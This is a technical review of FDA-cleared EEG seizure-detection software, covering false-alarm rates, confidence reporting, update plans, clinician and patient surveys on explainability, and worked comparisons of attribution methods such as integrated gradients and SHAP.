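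The summary gives much less detail about how the software works. Ceribell does not state the type of algorithm or describe the recordings used to train it. The company reports checking performance by hospital and by recording length, but says only that the variation was acceptable.

### How many alarms are real

A rate of 0.1763 false alarms an hour sounds low, but it amounts to about 4.2 a day. The pass mark of 0.446 would allow about 10.7. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the patient has seizures:

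share of alarms that are real = (s × n) / (s × n + 24 × f)

Here s is the agreement, n is the patient's number of true episodes per day, and f is the number of false alarms per hour. For a patient with one true episode a day, Ceribell's overall figures give 0.939 / (0.939 + 4.23), so about 18% of alarms are real. The table repeats the calculation for other patients and for a hypothetical detector with 70% agreement and 0.446 false alarms an hour.

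| True episodes | Ceribell's overall result | Detector exactly at the pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One a week | 3% | 1% |
| One a day | 18% | 6% |
| Ten a day | 69% | 40% |

The calculation assumes that the average rates apply to the patient and that each episode causes one alarm. Notifications of continuous seizures are more often correct. If the patient had one such episode a day, about half of these notifications would be real, which is a good reason to respond to them first.

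Ceribell's summary doesn't give the share of alarms that were correct, and it omits the total hours of recording, so a reader cannot calculate it. The file for EpiWatch, a seizure detector that runs on an Apple Watch, does include this figure. According to Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that republishes FDA files, EpiWatch detected 46 of 47 tonic-clonic seizures, and 45.1% of its alarms were correct. The conference abstract *High accuracy for detecting tonic clonic seizures TCSs using an Apple Watch* reports 56 false alarms, of which 20 were other seizures with visible movement. The 45.1% share would not apply to every wearer. At the same rate of 0.083 false alarms a day, someone with one tonic-clonic seizure every three months could expect about one alarm in nine to be real.

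A nurse or neurologist who receives five alarms a day from one patient, four of them false, mainly needs help rejecting false alarms quickly and safely. The trace is essential, and it has to start early enough to show whether the rhythm evolves. Because a headband trace can contain several rhythms at once, the reader would also benefit from knowing which channels and seconds raised the score, provided this information has high fidelity. A list of the usual causes of false alarms and a record of the patient's earlier alarms would help too, and neither needs an attribution method. If staff have already rejected six alarms caused by the same chewing rhythm, the seventh is easier to judge.

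Ceribell's summary does not break down the false alarms by cause. Some may not be clear mistakes, because an alarm on a pattern that only one of the three experts called a seizure would count as false.

### Epitel's confidence levels

Epitel's REMI system records EEG from wireless sensors at four places on the scalp. Its two detection modules show a confidence level for each event, which Ceribell's earlier device did not. The comparison table in Innolitics' *REMI-AI Rapid Detection Module (REMI-AI RDM)* describes confidence as the likelihood that the event is not a false positive. The software displays it as Low, Moderate, High or Very High, with a range of percentages.

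Neither module's summary reports what share of the marks at each level were real, so a doctor can't tell from the public files whether nine in ten "High" marks are real or one in three.

The Discrete Detection Module marks seizures of at least ten seconds in completed recordings. Its FDA (2024) file, K231779, describes a test on 50 patients, 31 of whom had seizures. Each patient wore the sensors alongside an ordinary 19-channel EEG, and three epileptologists identified the seizures in the 19-channel recording by majority. The module found 75 of the 87 seizures (86.2%) and made 415 false marks in 2,562.5 hours. If each detected seizure produced one mark, about 15% of the marks were correct.

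The experts who decided which marks were real had 19 channels, while a doctor using the module reviews four. Seizures and false marks that are obvious on the full recording may be hard to recognise on the reduced one. Epitel asked representative epileptologists to evaluate the marks for usability, but did not report in its summary whether they could separate the 75 from the 415.

Epitel gives results for individual patients, which Ceribell does not. The false alarm rate averaged 0.176 an hour across patients, or about four a day, but ranged from zero in four patients to 0.929 an hour, or about 22 a day. A doctor who knew only the average would badly misjudge the rate for patients at either end. The share of seizures found ranged from 50% to 100%.

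The Rapid Detection Module, cleared in October 2024 as K240408, notifies a phone app during the recording when seizure activity fills at least 30 seconds of the last five minutes. Each notification includes the percentage of time and the confidence level. The indications for use exclude intensive care and electrographic status epilepticus, a prolonged or near-continuous seizure state on EEG. The clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, covers 44 patients, 22 of whom had a total of 54 seizures lasting at least 30 seconds. The module detected an average of 92.5% of a patient's seizures. False alarms averaged 0.117 an hour, but the highest rate for any patient was 1.03, or about 25 a day. Clinicians evaluated the notifications for usability and epileptologists evaluated the marks in the trace, but the summary reports only that the module met its criteria, without results for either group.

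Epitel also breaks down the Discrete Detection Module's training data, which covers 108 patients and 562 seizures, by age, sex, setting, seizure type and duration. Focal seizures made up 45% of the training seizures and 25% of the test seizures. However, Epitel does not report sensitivity by seizure type, so doctors cannot look up how well the module detects focal seizures. It does report sensitivity by setting. According to Innolitics, this was 87.5% in hospital and 80.0% at home, but only four of the patients recorded at home had seizures.

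### Ceribell's software for infants

In November 2025 Ceribell obtained clearance for a version of its seizure detection software for newborns, including premature ones, and infants under one year old (K252070). Innolitics' *Ceribell Infant Seizure Detection Software* reproduces the clearance file. This version has the same display as the one for older patients and had to meet the same pass marks. Three paediatric neurologists judged recordings from 713 patients, and the software found 91.4% of episodes at the lowest burden threshold, with 0.204 false alarms an hour.

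This time Ceribell applied the pass marks only to the results for all patients combined. Its table also gives results for three age groups, some of which would have failed. In the youngest babies, recorded 25 to 36 weeks after the mother's last period, the upper bound for false alarms was 0.458 an hour. The lower bound for agreement on continuous seizures was 60%, although this came from only eight episodes. This group had 0.357 false alarms an hour, or between eight and nine a day, compared with fewer than four a day for babies at 37 to 44 weeks.

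Because the numbers are small, these failures are only weak evidence that the software is worse at finding continuous seizures in premature babies. The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because the two groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. Nothing in the summary suggests that a notification for a premature baby includes a warning about this, so a neonatal nurse would have to learn it from the published table or from training.

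### Persyst 15 and Ceribell's review software

The FDA (2025) cleared version 15 of Persyst's multifunction EEG review software (K252160) in October 2025. The reader sees marks for possible seizures, a seizure probability, notifications on screen or by email, and the original trace. Innolitics' *Persyst 15 EEG Review and Analysis Software (Persyst 15 (P15))* reproduces the indications for use, which state that the adult detector can work with ten electrodes instead of a full set but will then miss more seizures.

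The program also calculates and displays measures such as rhythmicity and left-right symmetry. If rhythmicity rises at the moment of a mark, the reader has more reason to believe that a seizure occurred. But the detector may not have relied on rhythmicity, so these displays don't strictly explain the mark.

The FDA's public file for Persyst 15 contains no test results. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, Persyst filed a "statement", which the law permits instead of a summary. A hospital using public FDA documents to compare Persyst 15 with Ceribell's detector will therefore find detailed figures only for Ceribell's. Persyst may have published studies elsewhere, but the FDA did not require it to publish them to get clearance.

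Ceribell's Neurology Review Software (K260998), cleared in June 2026, marks epileptiform abnormalities, such as spikes, and reduces artifacts in the trace. It is not strictly a seizure detector, but its clearance shows that the FDA's approach has not changed. Innolitics' *Ceribell Neurology Review Software* reproduces the file, in which Ceribell reports 98.3% agreement with three blinded experts on recordings from 1,362 patients, and 0.286 false marks an hour. The thresholds for passing are again 70% agreement and 0.446 false marks an hour.

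The artifact function matters for explanation because it alters the signal a reader uses to check a mark. Ceribell tested it on 120 recordings and found that it distorted the signal slightly less than Persyst's equivalent. The indications for use still include a warning that it may change waveforms from the brain and that any interpretation must refer to the original trace.

Ceribell compared this product with autoSCORE, an earlier program that gives the probability of an abnormality and classifies it into predefined types, including epileptiform and non-epileptiform. Such a label is more informative than a mark alone because it shows how the software classified the abnormality, but it does not identify the signal features that led to that classification.

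### The six files compared

| Product and clearance | What the user sees | What the manufacturer reports testing | Tests with readers or of explanations | Update plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epitel Discrete Detection Module, January 2024 | Marks in a four-channel trace, confidence level | 50 patients; 86.2% of seizures found, 0.162 false alarms an hour | Epileptologists evaluated usability of marks; no explanation test reported | Yes |
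| Epitel Rapid Detection Module, October 2024 | Notification, percentage of time in seizure, confidence level, marks in the trace | 44 patients; 92.5% of seizures found per patient, 0.117 false alarms an hour | Clinicians and epileptologists evaluated usability; no explanation test reported | Yes |
| Ceribell, April 2025 | Marks in the trace, notification with burden category | 1,701 patients; 93.9% agreement, 0.176 false alarms an hour | Usability standard named without details; no explanation test reported | Yes |
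| Persyst 15, October 2025 | Marks, seizure probability, notifications, calculated measures, original trace | No results in the public file | No information in the public file | No |
| Ceribell infant software, November 2025 | Marks in the trace, notification with burden category | 713 patients; 91.4% agreement, 0.204 false alarms an hour | Usability standard named without details; no explanation test reported | Yes |
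| Ceribell review software, June 2026 | Marks for epileptiform abnormalities, trace with reduced artifact | 1,362 patients; 98.3% agreement, 0.286 false marks an hour | None reported | No |

Some of the uniformity probably comes from the 510(k) process, which compares a new device with one already cleared, called the predicate. Ceribell's infant software had the 2025 version as its predicate, and the 2025 version had Ceribell's earlier device. Epitel used that earlier device as the main predicate for its Rapid Detection Module and also adopted the 0.446 limit, although its previous module had used a stricter limit of 0.35. The summaries contain no clinical reason for 0.446. If older detectors did not explain their alarms, comparison with them also gives makers of new detectors little incentive to add explanations.

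### What the update plans allow

Four of the six products have a predetermined change control plan, which gives the manufacturer advance permission to update an algorithm without a new application. All four plans allow the manufacturer to add training data and optimise the algorithm. Ceribell must test each new version on independent data against the existing acceptance criteria, then update the manual and notify customers. Epitel must test on both the old validation set and an updated one, and promises release notes describing any changes customers may experience.

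The public summary of Ceribell's plan would allow an update that is worse in some respects. False alarms could rise from 0.18 to 0.40 an hour, and the new version would still pass if the confidence interval were narrow enough. The plan's stated aim is to improve performance, and its full text may well forbid such a decline, but customers cannot confirm this from the summary. Epitel's release notes are a better model for informing clinicians who have learned which alarms to distrust. Neither company's summary includes a check on whether an update changes the causes of false alarms.

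### What the public files leave out

eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires enough detail for a reader to understand why the FDA found the device equivalent. Manufacturers submit far more than that to the FDA. Its reviewers may have seen false alarms sorted by cause, figures for each confidence level, or attribution maps that the developers used internally. The user manuals may also contain some of this. The absence of such tests from the summaries shows only that the manufacturers did not present them publicly as a basis for clearance.

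The usability tests are the hardest to interpret. Ceribell cites IEC 62366-1, a standard on whether people can use a device safely, but doesn't describe the participants, tasks or results. Testers could have asked nurses what they would do after a notification, or only checked whether they could find the right button.

The summaries also contain small errors. Epitel reports that its Rapid Detection Module found every seizure in "23 of the 31 patients", although only 22 patients in that test had seizures. The same numbers appear in the earlier module's summary, so someone probably copied the sentence from there. Ceribell's 2025 summary lists the previous detector's minimum age as 8 in one table row and 18 in another.

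Anyone can request more information about Persyst 15. Under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, a company that files a statement must send its safety and effectiveness information within 30 days to anyone who requests it. The company may remove patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the removed material could well include how the detector reaches its output.

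## What clinicians and patients say they need

Manufacturers obtained clearance for their seizure detectors without reporting any tests of explanations for individual alarms. Researchers have used interviews and surveys to ask clinicians and patients whether they would want such explanations. The studies are small, and none of those discussed below asked people about a seizure detector they were using. The most closely related studies cover brain implants, planned EEG software and seizure prediction. Participants asked more often about a program's data, errors and consequences than about its calculations.

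### Clinicians on devices that respond to brain signals

Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 13 neurologists, 5 neurosurgeons and 2 psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland. Closed-loop devices record brain activity and adjust their electrical stimulation in response. Some treat Parkinson's disease, while others, called responsive neurostimulators, detect seizures.

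Nine of the 20 clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of network layers. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque and were willing to use them anyway. Some pointed out that conventional brain stimulation helps people with Parkinson's disease even though nobody fully understands how. One clinician thought engineers did need to understand the algorithm so that they could find errors and keep the device safe.

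Eleven were most concerned about the output. They wanted to know whether it was safe, whether it helped patients and what the device would do with it. Seven wanted firm safety limits, for example to prevent harm while a patient is driving.

Fewer asked about the training data. Four doubted that it covered the full range of symptoms and wanted to know whether it represented their own patients. Nine thought charts or summary statistics of the data would help. Three research-minded clinicians wanted the raw data behind a decision. Three others mentioned noise and artifacts in brain recordings and wanted developers to report how they had dealt with them.

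Only three of the 20 clinicians brought up formal explanation tools without prompting. They mentioned counterfactuals, which describe how a different input would have changed the output, and rankings of the most influential inputs. Schopp and colleagues still recommend that developers adapt SHAP for neurology. SHAP is a common method that divides a model's output among its inputs. So few mentions are weak support for the recommendation, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because doctors who have never used such a tool are unlikely to ask for one.

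One clinician's story is a stronger argument for explanations than the counts are. In a project with a start-up, a data scientist was pleased to find that a hormone level influenced an algorithm's prediction. The clinician recognised the hormone as a proxy for a drug given only to very sick patients, which made the finding clinically meaningless. They caught the error because a doctor read a list of the influential inputs. The same kind of check could catch a seizure detector that relies on chewing, though developers could do it before the product reaches a ward.

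The sample leans towards senior academics. All 20 participants had published in the field, nine were professors and 18 were men. Schopp and colleagues also argue that explanation is especially hard in this area because clinicians usually cannot read the raw brain signals. Epileptologists read EEG every day, so this applies less to them, but it does apply to a nurse who receives an alarm from a headband.

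### Accuracy before explanation

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Hospitals have used such software for decades, so these clinicians could speak from experience. Most did not trust it, and several had learned in training to ignore it. One junior doctor remembered being terrified when the machine reported a heart attack that the doctor could not see in the trace.

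Most of them were more hopeful about future AI. If an algorithm was highly accurate, they did not particularly want to know how it reached its decision. An emergency doctor said "I actually want to know less", because clinical work already brings too much information.

Some clinicians would accept an unexplained program if it were nearly always right, but present seizure detectors often aren't. For a patient with one true episode a day, most of Ceribell's alarms would be false, so those clinicians' acceptance doesn't extend to it. The junior doctor's problem, an alarm with no visible cause, would come up several times a day.

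The researchers also showed participants their own prototype, which coloured parts of the ECG trace. Participants liked seeing which parts the algorithm had used, although few cared whether the underlying method was explainable. Some feared that the colours would draw attention away from other abnormalities. They wanted to be able to switch the display on when needed and to keep access to the original data. One clinician said that highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". The clinician meant this as praise, but highlighting would add the same weight to a wrong conclusion.

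### A panel on EEG seizure software

Keikhosrokiani, Annunen and colleagues (2025), in *Requirement Analysis for Data-Driven Electroencephalography Seizure Monitoring Software*, asked specialists at Oulu University Hospital in Finland what new seizure software should do. In 2023 they ran a four-round Delphi study, in which a panel refines its answers from round to round. Each round had three to seven experts, including neurologists, clinical neurophysiologists and a specialist in EEG signal processing.

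The experts wanted to start with adults in the emergency department and intensive care, where patients may be in status epilepticus and help reading EEGs is scarce on evenings and weekends. The software should indicate a seizure's type and duration and help separate epileptic from non-epileptic events, with few artifacts and false alarms. Duration matters because prolonged seizures are dangerous.

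They also wanted video alongside the EEG. Facial expressions, eye movements and other visible signs help to identify a seizure, especially when the EEG barely changes. An attribution map of the EEG cannot show these signs. For example, video could show within seconds whether a rhythm over the temple came from the patient chewing.

The panel thought patients and family caregivers should not see the EEG analysis, because it might cause more problems than benefits. No patients took part, so this is a professional opinion about what patients need. It also comes from a handful of people at one hospital who were planning their own system.

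### What staff and patients in Norway worry about

*Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff and patients in clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that covers EEG and tests of nerves and muscles. Sixty-four staff replied, including 22 physicians, as did 129 of the 1,204 patients invited (11%). The staff response rate is unknown because department heads passed on the link. Those who replied were quite interested in AI, so the results probably overstate how welcome it is.

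Among patients, 65% worried that staff would rely too much on the AI's answers, and the same share worried about being unable to speak to a doctor when needed. Another concern, shared by 54%, was unclear responsibility for mistakes, and 50% feared that staff would not understand the system well enough. Staff, who chose from a different list, most often cited responsibility (70%), followed by dependence on AI and loss of diagnostic skill (63%). Just over half expected extra work, such as dealing with false positives or disagreements between the AI and the clinician. Both groups wanted health professionals to keep the final decision.

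The questionnaire included a scenario about carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist. A nurse technician tests the patient with help from an AI system that is as accurate as a physician, and decides that the patient does not need a specialist. More than 20% of physicians said they would trust this decision less than their own, and another 20% were unsure.

The British clinicians, who mostly said that accuracy would be enough, were imagining software that helped them decide, whereas the Norwegian scenario removes the physician from the decision. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. Dunker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether physicians objected to the AI, the technician's new role or unclear responsibility. Carpal tunnel syndrome is also milder than epilepsy and easier to test for in a standard way. A closer parallel would be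 a technician who discards a detector's marks before a doctor sees the recording, which the survey did not cover.

Many respondents cared where the training data came from. Norwegian data would increase the trust of 61% of staff and 47% of patients, while data from outside Europe would do so for only 6% and 10%. Some may have wanted data from patients like themselves. Others may trust Norwegian institutions, since about nine in ten respondents did not trust commercial suppliers to handle health data properly when training AI.

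In the free-text answers, respondents said their trust depends on documented clinical performance, representative training data, agreement with clinicians' judgement and being able to understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Dunker and colleagues did not count or formally analyse these answers. They argue that tools such as SHAP are unlikely to mean much to patients or clinicians, but they did not show respondents any such tools.

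### What people with epilepsy have been asked

The Norwegian patients had all undergone neurophysiological tests, but Dunker and colleagues do not report how many had epilepsy. Larger surveys are even more general. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. That figure gives little indication of what would help the others trust it.

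Studies that do involve people with epilepsy tend to be about tools other than seizure detectors. *Seizure Forecasting* covers the views of patients and caregivers on seizure forecasts. *User experience of a seizure risk forecasting app* considers whether such a tool can relieve fear without encouraging people to take risks. This matters for detectors too, because one that raises no alarm could falsely reassure people. In *Acceptance of Machine Learning for Medication Selection in Epilepsy*, researchers tested a questionnaire about software that helps to choose a drug. Neurologists asked for plain language and simple sentences, and one participant with epilepsy had to reread some questions.

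None of this shows what a patient wants to know when a weekly report lists four seizures they do not remember, though research on wearable devices comes closer.

### Showing experts real explanations

Most of these participants were discussing explanations they had never used. Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, instead built three prediction models and showed experts explanations of them. The data came from 40 patients with temporal lobe epilepsy whom a hospital in Freiburg had monitored before possible surgery.

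Each model was patient-specific. The researchers trained it on a patient's first three seizures and tested it on the rest, 104 seizures in all. It had to tell ordinary interictal EEG from EEG recorded in the 30 to 60 minutes before a seizure. The three models differed in how much of their working a person can follow:

- **Logistic regression** adds up a few measured features of the signal, each multiplied by a weight that anyone can read.
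- **An ensemble of 15 support vector machines** takes a vote among models that each learn a boundary between the two kinds of EEG.
- **An ensemble of three convolutional neural networks** works on the EEG directly, without features that people have chosen.

All three performed poorly:

| Model | Average share of seizures predicted | Average false alarms per hour | Patients with better-than-chance results |
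|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13% | 0.40 | 5 of 40 |
| Support vector machines | 17% | 0.87 | 7 of 40 |
| Neural networks | 4% | 0.18 | 3 of 40 |

The researchers then chose nine patients, covering both the models' successes and failures, and prepared explanations that included the features and their weights, SHAP values, counterfactuals and plots of the model's smoothed score over time. For the neural networks, they marked the parts of the EEG that most influenced the output. They first interviewed 10 data scientists, revised the material, and then interviewed 10 neurologists and EEG technicians at an epilepsy centre. They drew four lessons from the interviews.

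Much of the conversation was about what the model measured. The researchers recommend features that clinicians already know, such as the share of the signal's power in each frequency band. The positions of the chosen electrodes were less helpful because they could not expose a mistake. Electrodes near the region where the patient's seizures begin increased trust, but distant ones did not count against the model, since seizures may involve networks that spread across the brain.

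The interviewees found plots of the detector's score over time the most intuitive. In one plot, the score rose steadily after midnight, set off a false alarm and peaked shortly before a real seizure. Everyone accepted that the alarm counted as false only because the change in the brain had begun earlier than the training labels assumed. They may have been right, but nobody had tested this, and the plot had led them to count an error in the model's favour.

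Clinicians and data scientists need to check that they mean the same thing. Many clinicians thought of the period before a seizure as a sudden change lasting seconds, while the data scientists were looking for a slow change lasting most of an hour. The data scientists were reassured when the 15 support vector machines agreed with each other, but clinicians were reluctant to say whether this reassured them.

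Explanations are conjectures and should be tested. Clinicians suspected that a model might do well merely because a patient's seizures occurred at similar times of day. To test this, the researchers compared the EEG-based logistic regression models with a program that used only the clock times of the training seizures. When used to indicate periods of high risk, the EEG models caught 29% of seizures, with an hour and a half of warning. The clock program caught 15%, with almost three hours of warning, so the EEG models had learned more than the time of day.

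Pinto's doctoral thesis, *Towards the Interpretation of Machine Learning Seizure Prediction Models* (2022), includes the same interviews and adds a fifth lesson, which is to explain a system at different levels.

#### Patient 8902

One patient's logistic regression model predicted both test seizures with only 0.11 false alarms an hour. Five of its seven features measured gamma activity (above about 30 Hz). This made clinicians suspicious, because scalp electrodes pick up little gamma activity from the brain but a lot from muscles. They and the researchers discussed whether the patient made jerking movements before seizures, in which case the model had learned to recognise the jerks.

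Pinto and colleagues had no video of the patient, so they retrained the model several times, each time on a single type of feature, such as slow delta waves, gamma waves, total power or signal variance. Muscle artifacts appear mainly in the faster beta and gamma bands. Muscle would have been the likely cause if only the models trained on those bands had reacted before the seizures.

All the versions behaved much alike before the first test seizure. Most still did before the second, though the delta, theta and total-power versions would have raised more false alarms, and the gamma and alpha versions would have raised none. The researchers rejected the muscle explanation and concluded that the patient's whole EEG background probably changed before seizures.

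That conclusion is too strong. Jerking also shifts the electrodes and their wires, which can cause large, slow swings in the signal, so a patient's movement might also produce a change across all bands. The retrained models also differ from the original, so their behaviour cannot show what the original's gamma features were picking up. The test covered two seizures, and the researchers designed it after seeing the results, a limitation they acknowledge. Video would have been much better evidence.

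In a master's thesis from the same laboratory, *On the clinical acceptance of EEG seizure prediction methodologies*, Batista (2022) repeated the exercise on this patient and three others with support vector machines. Batista concluded that in some cases different sets of features can make a model behave in entirely different ways. The similarity between the versions for patient 8902 may therefore not hold for other patients.

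Even so, the explanation was useful because its list of seven features was enough for clinicians to name a specific possible error, which the researchers could then look for.

### How far this carries over to detection

Pinto and colleagues conclude that explanations of seizure prediction should be used to improve the system, not to justify its decisions. This conclusion suits prediction, where clinicians found no pattern in the stretches of recording that had most influenced the neural networks. That finding is weak evidence against highlighting in detection, because there the reader can usually compare the highlighted area with a visible rhythm.

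The clinicians also did not object to the less transparent models. Pinto and colleagues suggest that this may be because so little is known about what precedes a seizure. Neurologists know what a seizure itself looks like, so they could be more demanding of a detector. Because the models performed poorly, the study may not show how clinicians would use explanations of models that mostly work.

Clinicians' distrust of artifacts should carry over to seizure detectors. One clinician's rule was "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact." Clinicians wanted to know how the models would behave while patients ate, got up or scratched their heads, activities that also cause false alarms in seizure detectors. A manufacturer could test its detector during these activities and publish the results without explaining any individual alarm.

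The same group's earlier paper, *On the clinical acceptance of black-box systems for EEG seizure prediction* (Pinto, Leal and colleagues, 2022), is a qualitative study of the literature, without interviews. It concludes that prediction models need explanations people can understand, but need not be inherently interpretable. In the supplement, Pinto, Leal and colleagues add that people readily trust an opaque model while it is right, and want an explanation when it is wrong. For a detector, this applies mainly to false alarms, because a missed seizure produces no detection to explain.

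### A list of needs

The table brings together what participants asked for. The last column suggests what each wish would mean for a seizure detector.

| Need | Evidence | What a detector could provide |
|---|---|---|
| The original recording | 3 of 20 clinicians in Schopp and colleagues; ECG readers in Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues | The unprocessed trace, including the minutes before the mark |
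| Channels and moments behind the alarm | ECG readers liked highlighting; electrode positions helped little in Pinto and colleagues | Highlighting that the reader can switch off |
| Type of signal behind the alarm | Experts in Pinto and colleagues | Familiar features, such as rhythm and frequency band |
| Onset, duration and seizure type | Oulu panel in Keikhosrokiani and colleagues, which stressed type and duration more than onset | Start and end times, and a seizure type if tests support it |
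| Course of the score | Experts in Pinto and colleagues | A plot from before the alarm until after it |
| Confidence | Schopp and colleagues report that clinicians valued it, but give no count | The share of past alarms at that level that were real |
| Artifact check | 3 of 20 clinicians in Schopp and colleagues; the Oulu panel; clinicians in Pinto and colleagues | Video, and a warning of likely muscle or movement |
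| Training population | 4 of 20 clinicians doubted coverage and 9 wanted charts in Schopp and colleagues; free-text answers in Dunker and colleagues | Ages, settings, seizure types and EEG backgrounds |
| Known failures | A few ECG readers; clinicians in Pinto and colleagues asked about daily activities | False alarms by cause, and results by patient group |
| Responsibility | 70% of staff and 54% of patients in Dunker and colleagues | A clear statement of who reviews the marks and who decides |

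Support for showing which channels mattered is mixed, and support for showing confidence levels is limited. These two items also need the most technical work, because the first requires an attribution method and the second requires checking scores against real outcomes. A manufacturer could describe the training population and known failures in a model card. Ceribell already does part of this by publishing results by age.

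### Why stated wishes are not enough

People do not always know what will help them. Most participants were judging imagined tools, and Schopp and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' limited interest in explanations may partly reflect how little AI they had used. Clinicians who now see no need for attribution maps might find them useful after a month of false alarms, and those who like highlighting might miss more seizures outside the highlighted area. Finding out whether explanations help requires experiments that measure readers' decisions with and without them.

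Clinicians' wish for a detector to agree with their own judgement is an especially unreliable guide to what they need. Clinicians in both the German-speaking and Norwegian studies said they trusted AI more when it agreed with them, but a detector is most valuable when it finds a seizure the reader would have missed. Experts also disagree with each other. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* cites agreement between pairs of experts of only 0.34 for seizures, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two neurologists could therefore draw opposite conclusions about a detector from the same correct alarm.

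## How attribution methods score an EEG recording

Some clinicians in the interview studies liked seeing which parts of a trace an algorithm had used. To show this, a developer needs a rule that divides the detector's score among the parts of the recording. Several rules are in common use, and they can disagree about the same alarm without any of them being wrong. In their survey of these rules, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a signal to be absent.

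In the formulas below, x is the recording, xᵢ is one part of it and f(x) is the detector's score. A part can be a single voltage sample, a whole channel or a measured feature such as the power in a frequency band. Developers usually explain the network's raw score, which a final step converts to a number between 0 and 1, so f(x) can be larger than 1.

### A detector with two inputs

Imagine a detector that measures only the rhythmic power in a left temporal channel, A, and in a right temporal channel, B. Its score is

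score = 2A + B + A·B

During an alarm, A and B both equal 1, so the score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.98. Two of the four points come from the left channel alone and one from the right channel alone. The methods differ in how they assign the last point, which is added only when both channels are active.

The simplest method is the plain gradient, also called saliency:

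share of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope for an input is how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. The slope for A is 2 + B = 3, and for B it is 1 + A = 2. Once a network's score has levelled off, further evidence barely changes it, so the slope can be close to zero even for the signal that caused the alarm.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the size of the input:

share of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

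Since both inputs are 1, the answer is again 3 and 2. Occlusion removes a part and records how far the score falls:

share of xᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

Setting A to 0 lowers the score from 4 to 1, a fall of 3. Setting B to 0 lowers it from 4 to 2, a fall of 2. The falls add up to 5 because the point that depends on both channels is counted twice. Each fall correctly measures the effect of removing that channel, but together they don't divide the score between the channels.

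Integrated gradients does divide it. The method needs a reference input, x′, which stands for "nothing happening". It moves in a straight line from the reference to the actual recording and averages the slope along the way:

share of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + t(x − x′) dt

With a reference of (0, 0), both inputs equal t at a fraction t of the way along the line. The slope for A is then 2 + t, which averages 2.5, and the slope for B is 1 + t, which averages 1.5. The shares add up to 4. Their sum always equals f(x) − f(x′), the recording's score minus the reference's score, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the average with 20 to 300 steps.

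Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP methods calculate or approximate them for a model's inputs:

share of xᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of parts, S is any set of the other parts, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are present. The method adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes to the score. Channel A contributes 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Channel B contributes 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.5.

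Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of a recording's parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Even if each channel counts as a single part, a 19-channel recording requires scores for 524,288 altered copies. A 60-second window of the kind SeizureTransformer analyses has 291,840 voltage samples, so an exact calculation for each sample is infeasible. Software therefore scores only some of the combinations or groups the voltage samples into larger parts.

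LIME also scores altered copies, then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the results. It chooses the shares that minimise

Σ over copies z of π(z) × [ f(copy z) − g(z) ]², where g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

In this formula, zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps part i and 0 if it doesn't, φᵢ is the share of part i, and φ₀ is a constant. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original recording. LIME usually adds a penalty that limits the number of terms in the sum. The example has four copies, with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 4. With equal weights, the best fit gives shares of 2.5 and 1.5. As the copies closest to the original gain weight, the shares move towards 3 and 2. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses a particular choice of weights that makes the fit reproduce Shapley values.

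| Method | Left channel (A) | Right channel (B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| LIME, depending on the weights | 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, reference (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

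Real networks have many more interactions than this one, so the gaps can be wider. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) reports substantial differences between gradient-based and Shapley-based explanations of one network that classifies depression from EEG.

### What the recording is compared with

The last row of the table uses a different reference. If this patient always has rhythmic activity over the right temple, B is 1 on an ordinary day, so the sensible "nothing happening" signal is (0, 1). That signal already scores 1, which leaves 3 points to explain. The left channel gets all 3, and the right channel gets none because its value has not changed.

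The detector and the recording are the same in both cases. With the first reference, a doctor would read that the right side supplied more than a third of the score, and with the second, that the alarm came entirely from the left. Both explanations are correct for the reference they use. The second is closer to how a neurologist reads EEG, as a change from the patient's own background. The first also shows that this patient's ordinary right-sided rhythm raises the detector's score, which puts the patient closer to a false alarm at all times.

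Developers often use a reference of zero, which in an EEG is a flat line rather than a normal recording of a resting brain. Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022) warn in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification* that a zero input is often inappropriate and makes the shares unreliable. To correct this, they calculate both integrated gradients and the much slower Shapley values for a single recording, then add the difference to the integrated gradients of every other recording.

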